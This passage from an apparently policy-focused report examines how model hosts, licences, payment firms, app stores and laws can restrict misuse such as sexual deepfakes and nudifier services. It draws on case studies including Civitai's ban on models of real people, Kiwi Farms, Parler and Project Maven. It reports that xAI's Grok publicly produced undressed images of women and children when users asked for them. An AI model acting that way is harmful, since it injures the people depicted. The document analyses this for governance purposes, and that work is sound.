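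GitHub had faced similar questions about ordinary software. In 2021 it removed code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft's email servers. Security researchers protested, since they routinely publish such code once a fix exists. GitHub then settled on a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks. It swiftly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, but left up a general face-swapping tool whose makers had told users not to abuse it. The rule about purpose was clear enough in these two cases, but enforcement was patchy, and Gorwa and Veale still found copies of DeepNude on GitHub in autumn 2023.

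### Removal and the milder measures

Gorwa and Veale found that hosts hesitate to remove a model with any plausible good use, and prefer to make it harder to get or run.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the file | New downloads from that site | Using existing copies, uploading them elsewhere |
| Switching off the demo and one-click set-up | Use by people without technical skills | Downloading the model and running it |
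| Requiring an account | Casual, anonymous downloads | Signing up with false details |
| Approving each downloader | Downloads by strangers | An approved user sharing the file |
| Hiding the model from search and front pages | Finding it by chance | Following a direct link |
| Attaching a licence that forbids some uses | Open misuse by firms with a reputation | Misuse in private |
| Filtering pictures made on the site | Misuse on the host's machines | Misuse at home |

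Short of removing a model, the strictest of these measures is approving each downloader, but one dishonest recipient can defeat it. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and someone soon put it on BitTorrent. BitTorrent users copy files directly from one another, so no hosting site can remove the model from it.

A host has much more control when it runs the model itself. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML generated pictures for Civitai's visitors on Amazon's servers. These companies could therefore refuse individual requests, as a developer that sells API access can. After 404 Media reported that OctoML's executives had said some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography", Civitai and OctoML introduced new safeguards. These would not have applied to a user who downloaded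 the same model and ran it at home.

### What European law requires of a host

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but becomes liable if it learns of a specific item and fails to remove it quickly. A complaint gives the host that knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful business to recognise the problem without a detailed legal investigation. Few complaints about a model would be that clear. Even where a fake nude of a named woman is plainly illegal, the legal status of a file that could produce one is much less certain.

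The act also requires hosts to apply their own terms proportionately. Its heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably also below the threshold. They point out that counting users suits social media better than model hosting, because a few people who download a model can affect many others with what they make.

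Gorwa and Veale found that the draft of the EU's AI Act treated hosts neither as developers nor as users of AI systems. Regulators might have called them distributors, but that would have clashed with the protection hosts have for material their users upload. The version adopted in 2024 likewise puts most of its duties on the companies that develop AI systems or put them to use, so a host in Europe decides most cases under its own terms. The authorities that enforce the Act can, however, order a takedown under separate product-safety rules.

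A host that fears liability can also remove too much. In October 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after the American record industry claimed the program broke copyright protections. GitHub restored it after taking legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. Civitai, which had fewer than ten reported employees in 2023, could hardly have afforded such a fund.

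### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The largest test of a host's power to refuse began with models of celebrities. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Wagner and Cetinic instead counted add-ons labeled as models of identifiable people and found 33,804, about 15% of all add-ons on the site.

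Hawkins and colleagues also checked the names of about 2,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found that 96% were of women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Makers reported that about 20 photographs were enough to train an add-on, and a tutorial claimed training took 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but they applied mainly to what visitors could see on the site. A model that could produce nude pictures of an actress was allowed as long as its sample pictures showed her clothed. Hawkins and colleagues found many model descriptions that only hinted at sexual use.

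In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media had also been reporting on the site's role in non-consensual pornography for almost two years. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models. That figure is plausible, since Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 2,400 celebrity models uploaded in December 2024 alone.

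Civitai gave uploaders a short period of notice. That gave people who wanted the files time to copy them, just as notice had given Cursor time to find a replacement. Civitai's users had been expecting this for years. After the site tightened its rules in 2023, one wrote that he had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model he liked.

According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised the copying on the chat service Discord, and some wrote software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media traced more than 5,000 re-uploaded models, about a tenth of the number Civitai had deleted. The total may be higher, because hundreds of people were still uploading and 404 Media could not look up every model.

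The uploaders gave the files names such as "Test model", so a search for an actress on Hugging Face found nothing. A separate website matched the old Civitai pages to the new locations. Hugging Face could have recognised many of the files, because Civitai identifies each one by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and an exact copy has the same hash. Hosts could share lists of banned hashes and check every upload against them. This would block unchanged copies, but altering any part of a file gives it a new hash.

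It is unclear whether the models broke Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found no rule that explicitly forbids copying a real person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues think such models probably violate a clause against publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasted Hugging Face's conduct with an article in which its executives had called for an end to deepfake pornography.

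### What the ban changed

Nobody appears to have counted the fake images of real people made before and after the ban, which would be the best measure of its effect. Several studies have looked instead at where the models went.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites up to May 2026 for image models advertised for uses that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947, most of them for sexual content. About 41% existed on more than one site, and 12% were still reachable through an archive after the original host banned them. The archive mostly links to files on other hosts and publishes no content rules. Models began moving there in large numbers on 24 April 2025, a day after Civitai tightened its general content policy and about a month before it banned content depicting real people.

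Of the models Wang and colleagues found, 935 copied a real person, compared with 34,439 in the earlier count by Hawkins and colleagues. The difference doesn't show a decline, because Hawkins and colleagues counted everything with the celebrity tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for keywords such as "NSFW" and kept only models that advertised a prohibited use.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied posts from January to March 2026 on a 4chan board where people ask for fake nudes. Links on the board led to 1,451 sexually explicit models, almost all through one archive, which the researchers chose not to name. Of the models shared through the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once. That figure overstates how many banned models survive, because the researchers counted only links that still worked. But people who know about the archive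 can still get many models that hosts have removed.

The ban may have moved some of the demand to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of these communities, found a brief rise in the sharing of models and tools there in July and August 2025. The rise came two months after the ban, so something else could have caused it.

The ban did make the models less visible. Before May 2025, a teenager with no contacts in these communities could type a singer's name into a popular website and see sample pictures. Afterwards, they had to know about an archive and, in many cases, be able to run the model themselves. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that such obstacles reduce harm even if they can't prevent it completely. It compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind an API with filters, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale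 use of it to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could switch off, and people soon used models derived from it to make such images. The comparison is good evidence for keeping weights private, but weaker evidence for removing files that people have already downloaded millions of times.

The ban probably cost model makers little income. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that celebrity models on Civitai had earned a total of about $1,500 in tips. Civitai also let users offer rewards for work they wanted, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of these offers were for LoRAs, which the buyer can reuse indefinitely. Larger sellers take payment elsewhere, so a ban removes their advertising but not their customers. Wang and colleagues found one such group that advertised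 through 668 models on three sites and had completed 914 paid commissions.

Private individuals probably gained least from Civitai's ban on models of particular people. Cui and colleagues estimate that 56% of the fake images and videos on the 4chan board were of people who weren't celebrities. Newer software can make a fake from a single photograph and a general model, without an add-on trained on that person, so the ban doesn't affect it. To stop this method, hosts would have to remove the general models too, or developers would have to build in safeguards that are harder to remove.

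### Two withdrawals of ordinary software

Programmers had withdrawn popular code long before anyone withdrew models. In March 2016 Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 small JavaScript packages from npm, the site where most JavaScript programmers get shared code. He was angry that npm had given the name of one of them, kik, to a messaging company. Another, left-pad, was 11 lines long and added spaces to the start of text. Thousands of programs downloaded it automatically whenever a developer built them, often because another package needed it, and those builds began to fail around the world.

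Another programmer published a replacement within about ten minutes. Some programs required the exact old version, so npm restored it about two hours later against its author's wishes. npm then changed its rules to make established packages harder to withdraw.

In September 2019, Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, deleted an add-on he had written, Chef Sugar, from GitHub and from RubyGems, a site for sharing Ruby code. He did so in protest after learning that Chef was selling to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The deletion caused failures for some of Chef's customers, but Chef republished the code within hours, as its open-source licence allowed. The chief executive at first defended the contract, but within days he announced that Chef wouldn't renew it. Publicity and objections from Chef's own employees probably did more to reverse the decision than the few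 hours of interrupted service.

In both cases the customers who suffered were downloading the code each time they needed it instead of keeping a copy. AI applications can have the same weakness if they fetch a model from Hugging Face whenever they start. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the standard copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which broke software that pointed to it. Other users uploaded copies, and a few months later Hawkins and colleagues found that people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. A withdrawal can cause a sudden interruption, but the interruption rarely lasts if someone has a copy and the right to share it.

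### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer can try to control a model after release by putting conditions in its licence. The best-known family of such licences, OpenRAIL, revokes permission from anyone who uses the model for listed purposes, such as predicting who will commit crimes or making realistic images of people without disclosing that the images are artificial. Hugging Face promoted these licences, and the share of its repositories that used one rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to 9.8% four months later. Other developers write their own conditions. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, exists only in Chinese and requires users to obey Chinese law.

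Nobody can enforce a model's licence without first discovering a breach. A person who runs a model at home sends nothing to its developer, so Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. Hugging Face lets developers require people to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading a model, but when Gorwa and Veale wrote, it didn't check whether those details were real.

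The developer must then be willing to sue, and many lack both the money and a reason to do so. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have a contract claim against the person who accepted the licence, but a much weaker one against someone who got the file from another user.

Hosts can enforce licences on the models they hold, but they have to interpret the terms. Copyright complaints usually concern whether someone had permission to distribute a work, which a host can often check. Rules about how a model may be used are harder to apply. Gorwa and Veale, for example, ask how a host should decide whether a pornographic image model produces "realistic" pictures of people when its makers could say the results look artificial.

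In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice because the licence of some underlying software prohibited religious and political activities. It published the complaint about the model with parts blacked out, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it came from the software's developers, a government or another user. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that the site still hosted models that did much the same with Joe Biden's voice. A vague licence lets a host remove political satire without saying that it objects to the satire.

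Licences probably work best on companies. A large firm has lawyers who read the terms, employees who might report a breach, and money that a developer could win in court. Most makers of sexual deepfakes have none of these.

### Who still needs a supplier after the download

Somebody who has a model file also needs a computer that can run it, and the requirements vary enormously. A chip can use weights quickly only if they are in its own fast memory. Suppose a language model has 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte. The weights then take up

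1.05 × 10^12 bytes = 1,050 gigabytes (GB).

Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 1,050 GB of weights alone need at least fourteen chips. The model also needs memory for active conversations, and companies usually rent these chips in groups of eight, so sixteen is more realistic. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost about $23,000 a month.

Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips needed, to seven, with some loss of quality. A user could also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, but the model would answer much more slowly.

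Anyone can download Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Ant Group's Ling-1T, which were both released in 2025 and have around a trillion parameters. Alibaba has published the weights of many models but sells Qwen3-Max, which it says has more than a trillion parameters, only as a service. A firm therefore can't tell from a model's size whether it can keep its own copy.

Most users of an open model that large still depend on a cloud provider after they download it, and the provider could refuse them. But sixteen chips is a small order that many companies could fill.

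People who use image add-ons depend far less on other suppliers. An add-on file is usually well under a gigabyte, and Cui and colleagues estimate that SDXL, a popular image model in the Stable Diffusion family, needs 8 GB of memory, which an ordinary gaming computer has. Wan 2.1, a video model they looked at, needs 24 GB, which only expensive home computers have. Someone with a suitable computer can keep making pictures without a cloud provider, a hosting site or a developer. Hosts therefore have the least control over small models, which people use for most sexual deepfakes, and get somewhat more help from other suppliers in controlling the largest language models.

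### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Gorwa and Veale had already described Hugging Face as a potential chokepoint for AI policy. In 2023 its investors included Nvidia and competitors such as AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, so none of them controlled it alone. The purchase would put the largest general host of open models under the company that supplies most of the world's AI chips.

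Owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia considerable influence over competitors. Hugging Face publishes Transformers, a software library that many developers use to load and run models, so Nvidia could make sure that new models work on its own chips first and leave AMD's customers to wait. Nvidia could also see which models are gaining users before anyone else does, and its own Nemotron models compete with those it would host. None of this would require refusing service to anyone. Nvidia could also rank a competitor's models low in search results or slow down technical support, which would be harder to prove than a ban.

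The purchase would add less to Nvidia's power to stop misuse. Nvidia sees little of what happens to its chips after a sale, so it couldn't easily refuse them to someone who had downloaded a banned file. It also earns money when people run open models, so it has a reason to keep as many of them available as possible.

The US government might find the combined company easier to influence than Hugging Face alone. Nvidia needs export licences to sell advanced chips to China, so it might be reluctant to refuse officials who asked it to remove a Chinese model from Hugging Face. Hugging Face is already based in New York and has to obey American law, so the main difference would be how willingly it agreed to informal requests. Chinese developers could still publish on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, and users could still copy the files from one another. Developers who rely on Hugging Face can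 cheaply protect themselves against a change in its policy by keeping their own copies of the models they use.

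## How well do payment firms, app stores and web hosts enforce rules?

Unlike someone who runs a copied model at home, a business that sells a model's output needs other companies so that customers can find it, visit its website or install its app, and pay. The most careful measurements of what those companies can stop predate the AI boom and come from computer scientists who looked for the weakest point in the spam trade.

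### Following spam to the bank

In 2010 most spammers worked on commission. Sponsors called affiliate programmes ran online shops for pills, imitation watches and pirated software, handled payment and delivery, and typically gave the spammer 30–50% of each sale. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied which of the companies these shops relied on would be hardest to replace.

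Researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and used software to visit the sites and sort them by affiliate programme. They then placed more than 100 orders, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and got the payment records from the company that issued the cards.

Each record identified the bank holding the seller's merchant account, which a shop needs to take cards. The 76 orders with usable records involved only 13 banks. When the researchers weighted the programmes by the amount of spam advertising them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods.

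| Supplier | Largest shares in the spam data | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar, which registers web addresses | NauNet of Russia, almost 40% of addresses | Minutes, and under $1 an address in bulk |
| Web host | Evolva of Romania, just over 10% of web servers | Little time, and as little as $30 a month |
| Seller's bank | Three banks, over 95% of goods | Days or weeks of checks |

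The registrar NauNet also had a large share of spam-advertised domains, but a spammer who lost a domain there could buy another elsewhere almost at once. Banks check applicants for merchant accounts, and few knowingly accept what the card industry calls high-risk sellers. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find a provider that would open an account for a high-risk seller in under five days. They placed orders for four more months, during which many affiliate programmes switched banks, but they found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

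Nobody could buy from every site, so the 95% figure assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank. The orders supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of online card payment to any bank on a blacklist. A modest number of test purchases would keep the list current, and the researchers expected to update it faster than a programme could open a new account.

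### Complaints to the card networks

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers and raised the fines for their banks. The card networks also agreed with the owners of counterfeited brands on a faster complaints procedure. Under it, a brand owner buys a counterfeit from a shop, the network traces the payment to the shop's bank, and the bank has to deal with the seller or face a fine.

A seller whose account closes can lose money held by its bank as well as a few days' trade. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. With a 180-day holdback, a programme taking $1 million a month would have about $600,000 held by its bank and could lose all of it.

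In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and obtained records of about 170 complaints against the programmes' accounts.

The software sellers fared worst. Microsoft began filing complaints in November 2011, according to slides by Savage (2013), one of the researchers on both studies. On 20 November a programme told its spammers that its bank had frozen its accounts, and two days later a programme announced that it was closing while it looked for a new payment processor. According to the slides, 90% of the programmes eventually folded, and the spammers still in business would no longer sell Microsoft's products. Microsoft's complaints were not the only cause, since Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that the software programmes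 relied on, collapsed in a fraud scandal at about the same time.

Pharmacies suffered less. Some closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and completed fewer orders. Savage attributes the difference to a more developed trade and to complaints that were less comprehensive and had less follow-up.

Surviving sellers learned to protect their accounts. McCoy (2016) explains that because a complaint depends on a test purchase, rogue payment processors built systems to reject buyers who looked like investigators while accepting real customers. They adapted ordinary anti-fraud software and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Brand owners therefore have to keep creating new buyer identities for their test purchases.

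A seller can also stop taking cards, but its customers may not follow. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a site that charged to knock other websites offline by flooding them with traffic. After researchers and police disrupted its PayPal accounts, vDOS switched to Bitcoin. Customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to switch with it. Some may have moved to a rival that still took PayPal, but vDOS's database wouldn't show that.

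### Kiwi Farms

Payment firms have much less power over an organisation that sells very little. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped serving the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2016, but it kept growing for six more years. Its members collect and publish personal information about people they dislike, often transgender or disabled people, and some of their targets have killed themselves.

On 5 August 2022 a forum member falsely told police in Canada that a transgender activist had committed murders, and police raided her home. On 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare protects websites from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which overwhelm a site with traffic. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) reconstructed what followed in *No Easy Way Out*.

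| Date in 2022 | Who withdrew | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 26–28 August | Internet providers discarding its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Activity fell by about 20%; a Russian address still worked |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian rival of Cloudflare | The Russian address failed |
| 6 September | hCaptcha, which screens out bots | Visitors moved among spare addresses |
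| 15 September | DiamWall, another protection firm, and the provider of its ".top" address | All addresses down by 18 September; back on 27 September |
| 23 October | Zayo, a major internet network, followed by others | Offline for a week; back on 30 October |

Cloudflare acted reluctantly. On 31 August it defended serving sites whatever their content, and said it would rather act on a court order than on public opinion. When it acted three days later, it cited an immediate threat to life and said the police were moving too slowly.

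Vu and colleagues could measure the damage closely because they had been copying the forum's public posts for years. They had 10.1 million posts by 59,200 users, 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and estimates of visits to six Kiwi Farms addresses. They compared July and August 2022 with the months after Cloudflare's withdrawal.

Searches for the forum's name initially rose sevenfold after Cloudflare acted, and visits rose by around half. By the end of the year, though, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. About 87% of casual members left, compared with 51% of core members, the 9% of members who had written four-fifths of the posts. The core members who stayed still posted about three times a day, down from 3.5.

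While the forum was offline, its members talked on Telegram, and they returned when it came back online. Few seem to have moved to Lolcow Farm. Almost 1,500 newcomers joined the forum, and for the first two weeks, software that rates abusive language scored their posts 2 to 2.5 times higher for toxicity than before.

Activity, which had halved, also returned to its earlier level at some point after the study period. Further attacks and cut-offs followed, and between May and July 2023 the forum ran mainly on the dark web, which people reach with special software.

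Vu and colleagues think the effort failed because nobody stopped the owner. He kept backups, fixed the software himself, built his own protection against attacks and set up his own hosting company. The police couldn't easily arrest him, since he publicly denounced his members' crimes. The campaigners lost interest, writing nearly 900 tweets on 25 August and almost none a month later. Their leader declared the forum dead and moved on to another campaign.

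The researchers had no data on offline harassment, so they couldn't tell whether the forum's victims were safer. Harassment could have dropped a lot when posts fell by half, or hardly at all if the members who left had only been reading and joking.

Being hard to replace can make a supplier less willing to refuse service, as it did with Harica, a Greek organisation that issued the certificates the forum's dark-web site used to prove its identity. Only one other authority offered such certificates. In May 2023 Harica announced that it would revoke them, and its staff received threats. It postponed the decision after someone politely pointed out how few alternatives the forum had.

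### Parler

Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services all stopped serving Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, within three days in January 2021. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, Google removed the app from its store on 8 January and Apple did the same on 9 January. Both said that Parler did too little about incitement to violence. Amazon Web Services stopped hosting Parler late on 10 January. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts to Parler for encouraging violence over the preceding weeks.

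Parler had built its service on Amazon's cloud and had no replacement ready, so it was offline for about five weeks. It came back on 15 February with the help of SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles. Far more suppliers refused Kiwi Farms, but it was never offline for nearly that long because its owner could rebuild the site himself.

The app stores refused service for longer and won more changes. Apple readmitted Parler in May 2021, after Parler agreed to moderate its iPhone app more strictly. Posts that Parler classed as hate were hidden in the app but stayed on its website. Google did not readmit Parler until September 2022.

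Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used panels of American internet users to track where Parler's members went while it was offline. The members spent more time on similar networks such as Gab and Rumble, enough that their overall activity on fringe social media didn't fall. They probably spread out because they had several close substitutes and no date for Parler's return, whereas Kiwi Farms' members had Telegram channels run by the same people as the forum and could expect it to return within days.

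### Sites that undress people

A nudifier is an AI service that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Like spammers, the people who run these sites and apps do it for money, so they need payment firms as well as hosts. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on over a hundred sources to map the technologies these businesses use, and sorts them into 11 categories, including training datasets, search engines and payment processors.

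The online publication Indicator audited 85 nudifier sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers log in with a Google account. Indicator valued the trade at more than $36 million.

These numbers show that a few large companies could inconvenience most of the nudifier trade within hours, but they give little indication of how long the effect would last. The spam studies suggest that hosting is easy to replace, and a site that loses Google's log-in can ask for an email address and a password instead. Cutting off payment should work better. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, noting that nudifier sites displayed the firms' logos. They asked the firms to find and remove these sellers without waiting for complaints. A similar letter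 asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer searchers away from such tools.

The letters were requests, and there seems to be no published count of the accounts that payment firms closed as a result. Payment firms had already influenced Civitai, which cited their pressure as one of its reasons for banning models of real people.

A supplier's refusal may have closed the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users, who watched videos, commissioned new ones and taught one another to make them. In May 2025 it shut down, with a notice that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service and that data loss made it impossible to continue. The notice didn't name the provider.

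MrDeepFakes apparently lacked the backups that saved Kiwi Farms, and its operators had other reasons to stop. Congress had just passed a law on intimate deepfakes, and in the same week journalists named a man they had linked to the site. The threat of exposure may have deterred whoever would otherwise have rebuilt it, which Vu and colleagues think refusals alone can't do.

App stores matter more for nudifiers that run on phones. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or nearly so. The apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. That is about 17 cents a download, so many users probably wanted a general photo editor and never paid. Apple and Google review apps before selling them and take a share of the revenue, but they had missed or tolerated these. They removed dozens of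 them after journalists reported the findings.

Refusing service to Grok, xAI's chatbot, was much harder. In late December 2025 users of X began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and it publicly posted about 6,700 of the resulting images an hour. xAI runs its own data centres and social network, so no host could easily stop it. Apple and Google could still remove Grok and X from their app stores, and three Democratic senators asked them to on 9 January 2026.

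That day X restricted image requests to the Grok account so that only paying subscribers could make them. Ding and colleagues note that anyone could still make the pictures for free on Grok's website and in its app, because several interfaces gave access to the same model. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then, neither store had removed the apps.

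In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over the images, which had stayed private for about three months. It's hard to say how much effect the threat had, because within a few days in January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. Removing the app would have drawn Apple into a public fight with Musk, and existing users would have kept it on their phones.

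### Laws that require suppliers to refuse

Most American laws on sexual deepfakes punish the people who make or share them. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found only five that explicitly targeted technology companies. The federal Take It Down Act requires public platforms to delete a reported image within 48 hours, but does not require this of the web hosts or payment firms that serve "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images.

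California's AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that supply services to deepfake pornography businesses. Once a supplier has received evidence that its service keeps such a business running, it has 30 days to stop providing it. If it doesn't stop, a court will presume that it is knowingly helping. Victims can sue for up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, and public prosecutors can also seek penalties.

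This gives suppliers the incentive that Kraakman thought private gatekeepers often lack. A payment firm earns very little from one nudifier and could lose far more in a single case. The duty begins only when somebody sends evidence, so the supplier doesn't have to inspect every customer. No supplier appears to have faced a published judgment under the 30-day rule so far. American hosts may argue that federal law, which shields online services from liability for what others post, overrides the rule.

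Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a court decides whether other companies must cut off an online service. If a service breaks the act and doesn't fix the problem, the regulator Ofcom can ask the court for a business disruption measure. A service restriction order requires payment firms, advertising companies or search engines to stop dealing with the service. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to block it. Ofcom can seek an interim order if the risk of harm is too serious to wait.

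While the act was still a bill, Vu and colleagues doubted that such orders would achieve much. Cloudflare and the other firms took hours or days to act against Kiwi Farms, but a regulator would take months if it had to assess each move by the forum and return to court. The act as passed partly addresses this, because one order can cover several suppliers. But a site can still switch to a supplier that the order doesn't name, and companies abroad may ignore a British court order.

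Ofcom mentioned these powers when it opened its investigation of X over Grok on 12 January 2026. It doesn't appear to have obtained an order against anyone yet, so it is still unknown whether the powers work.

### Refusing lawful customers

Payment firms refuse some lawful customers as well as criminals. Hamdani worries that liable intermediaries will turn away innocent customers, and banks may do the same because they can be fined for bad sellers. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Mastercard's rules for adult websites were driving lawful sex workers out of business. The rules require sites to check every performer's identity and review material before publication.

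In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment firms to stop serving shops that sold video games about rape and incest. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, removed many titles. The smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult work from search, including much that the campaigners hadn't mentioned, while it reviewed its catalogue. Mastercard said it had not judged any game or asked for restrictions. Valve replied that the pressure had come through banks and payment processors, which had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that might harm its brand. The games' developers had no contract with Mastercard, the banks or the processors, and no one to appeal to.

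Pornhub is a strong example for defenders of payment enforcement. In December 2020, after the New York Times reported that the site carried videos of child abuse and rape, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments. Within days, Pornhub removed every video from uploaders whose identity it hadn't verified, which was most of the videos on the site. Victims had spent years asking it to delete recordings of their abuse. The removal also took down many lawful amateur videos, because the site had no quick way to tell them from videos of abuse.

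The harm to lawful sellers depends a good deal on how a payment firm defines its target. Levchenko and colleagues suggested blocking whole categories of goods at certain banks, which would also have stopped any honest pharmacy that used one of those banks. The complaints McCoy and colleagues studied were narrower, because each required a purchase that tied an illegal sale to a particular merchant account. An investigator could test a nudifier the same way, by paying it to undress a photograph of a consenting colleague. The payment firm would then have evidence against that seller and no reason to drop photo editors or adult websites that don't offer this service.

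## Can employees, data owners and rival firms refuse together?

A payment firm can close a seller's account on its own, but engineers, newspapers and AI developers need others to refuse with them. If an engineer objects to a project, the employer can usually give the work to a colleague. A newspaper that bars AI companies from its archive removes only a tiny share of their training data, and an AI developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

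### Why refusing together is harder

Scholars apply collective refusal, or withholding cooperation together, to more than strikes. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States. They treat the artists' avoidance of generative AI as collective resistance that takes continual work, not as a matter of taste. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) applies similar thinking to the researchers and engineers who build AI. Reis draws on the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, who argued that joint action needs a critical mass, a minimum number of people or amount of money, to start.

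Suppose a company has 50 engineers who can build a certain military system, and the project needs 40 of them. If ten refuse, the other 40 build it anyway, and the ten may lose promotions or their jobs. An eleventh refusal would stop the project, so each objector wants to know that at least ten others will refuse before taking the risk. Twenty engineers could object and still all work on the project, because none of them knows about the other 19.

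To refuse together, employees have to find one another, agree on what to refuse and when, and trust one another to go through with it, whereas a supplier can refuse on its own. A petition helps because it shows each signatory how many colleagues agree. But it doesn't withhold any work, and people risk much less by signing than by refusing work, so a petition probably overstates how many would refuse.

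Employers can also train or hire replacements, so the eleven refusals stop the project only for as long as that takes. AI researchers have an advantage. Reis cites Haydn Belfield, who attributes their past successes to a shared culture and high demand for a limited number of people.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology, and most of its employees learned of this from the press in March 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology.

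Most of the signatories only made a demand, but a few people withheld work. About a dozen resigned. According to Bloomberg, nine engineers also refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's data from other networks. Google needed it to win more sensitive government contracts. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

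The employees changed what Google did, at least for a while. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The employees didn't stop Maven, because the Pentagon had other suppliers, including Palantir. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that American forces have used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

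### Letters and a union at Google DeepMind

Later campaigns against military work have achieved less. Google dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply the Israeli government and military, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Microsoft only partly met the demands of its staff campaign in 2025.

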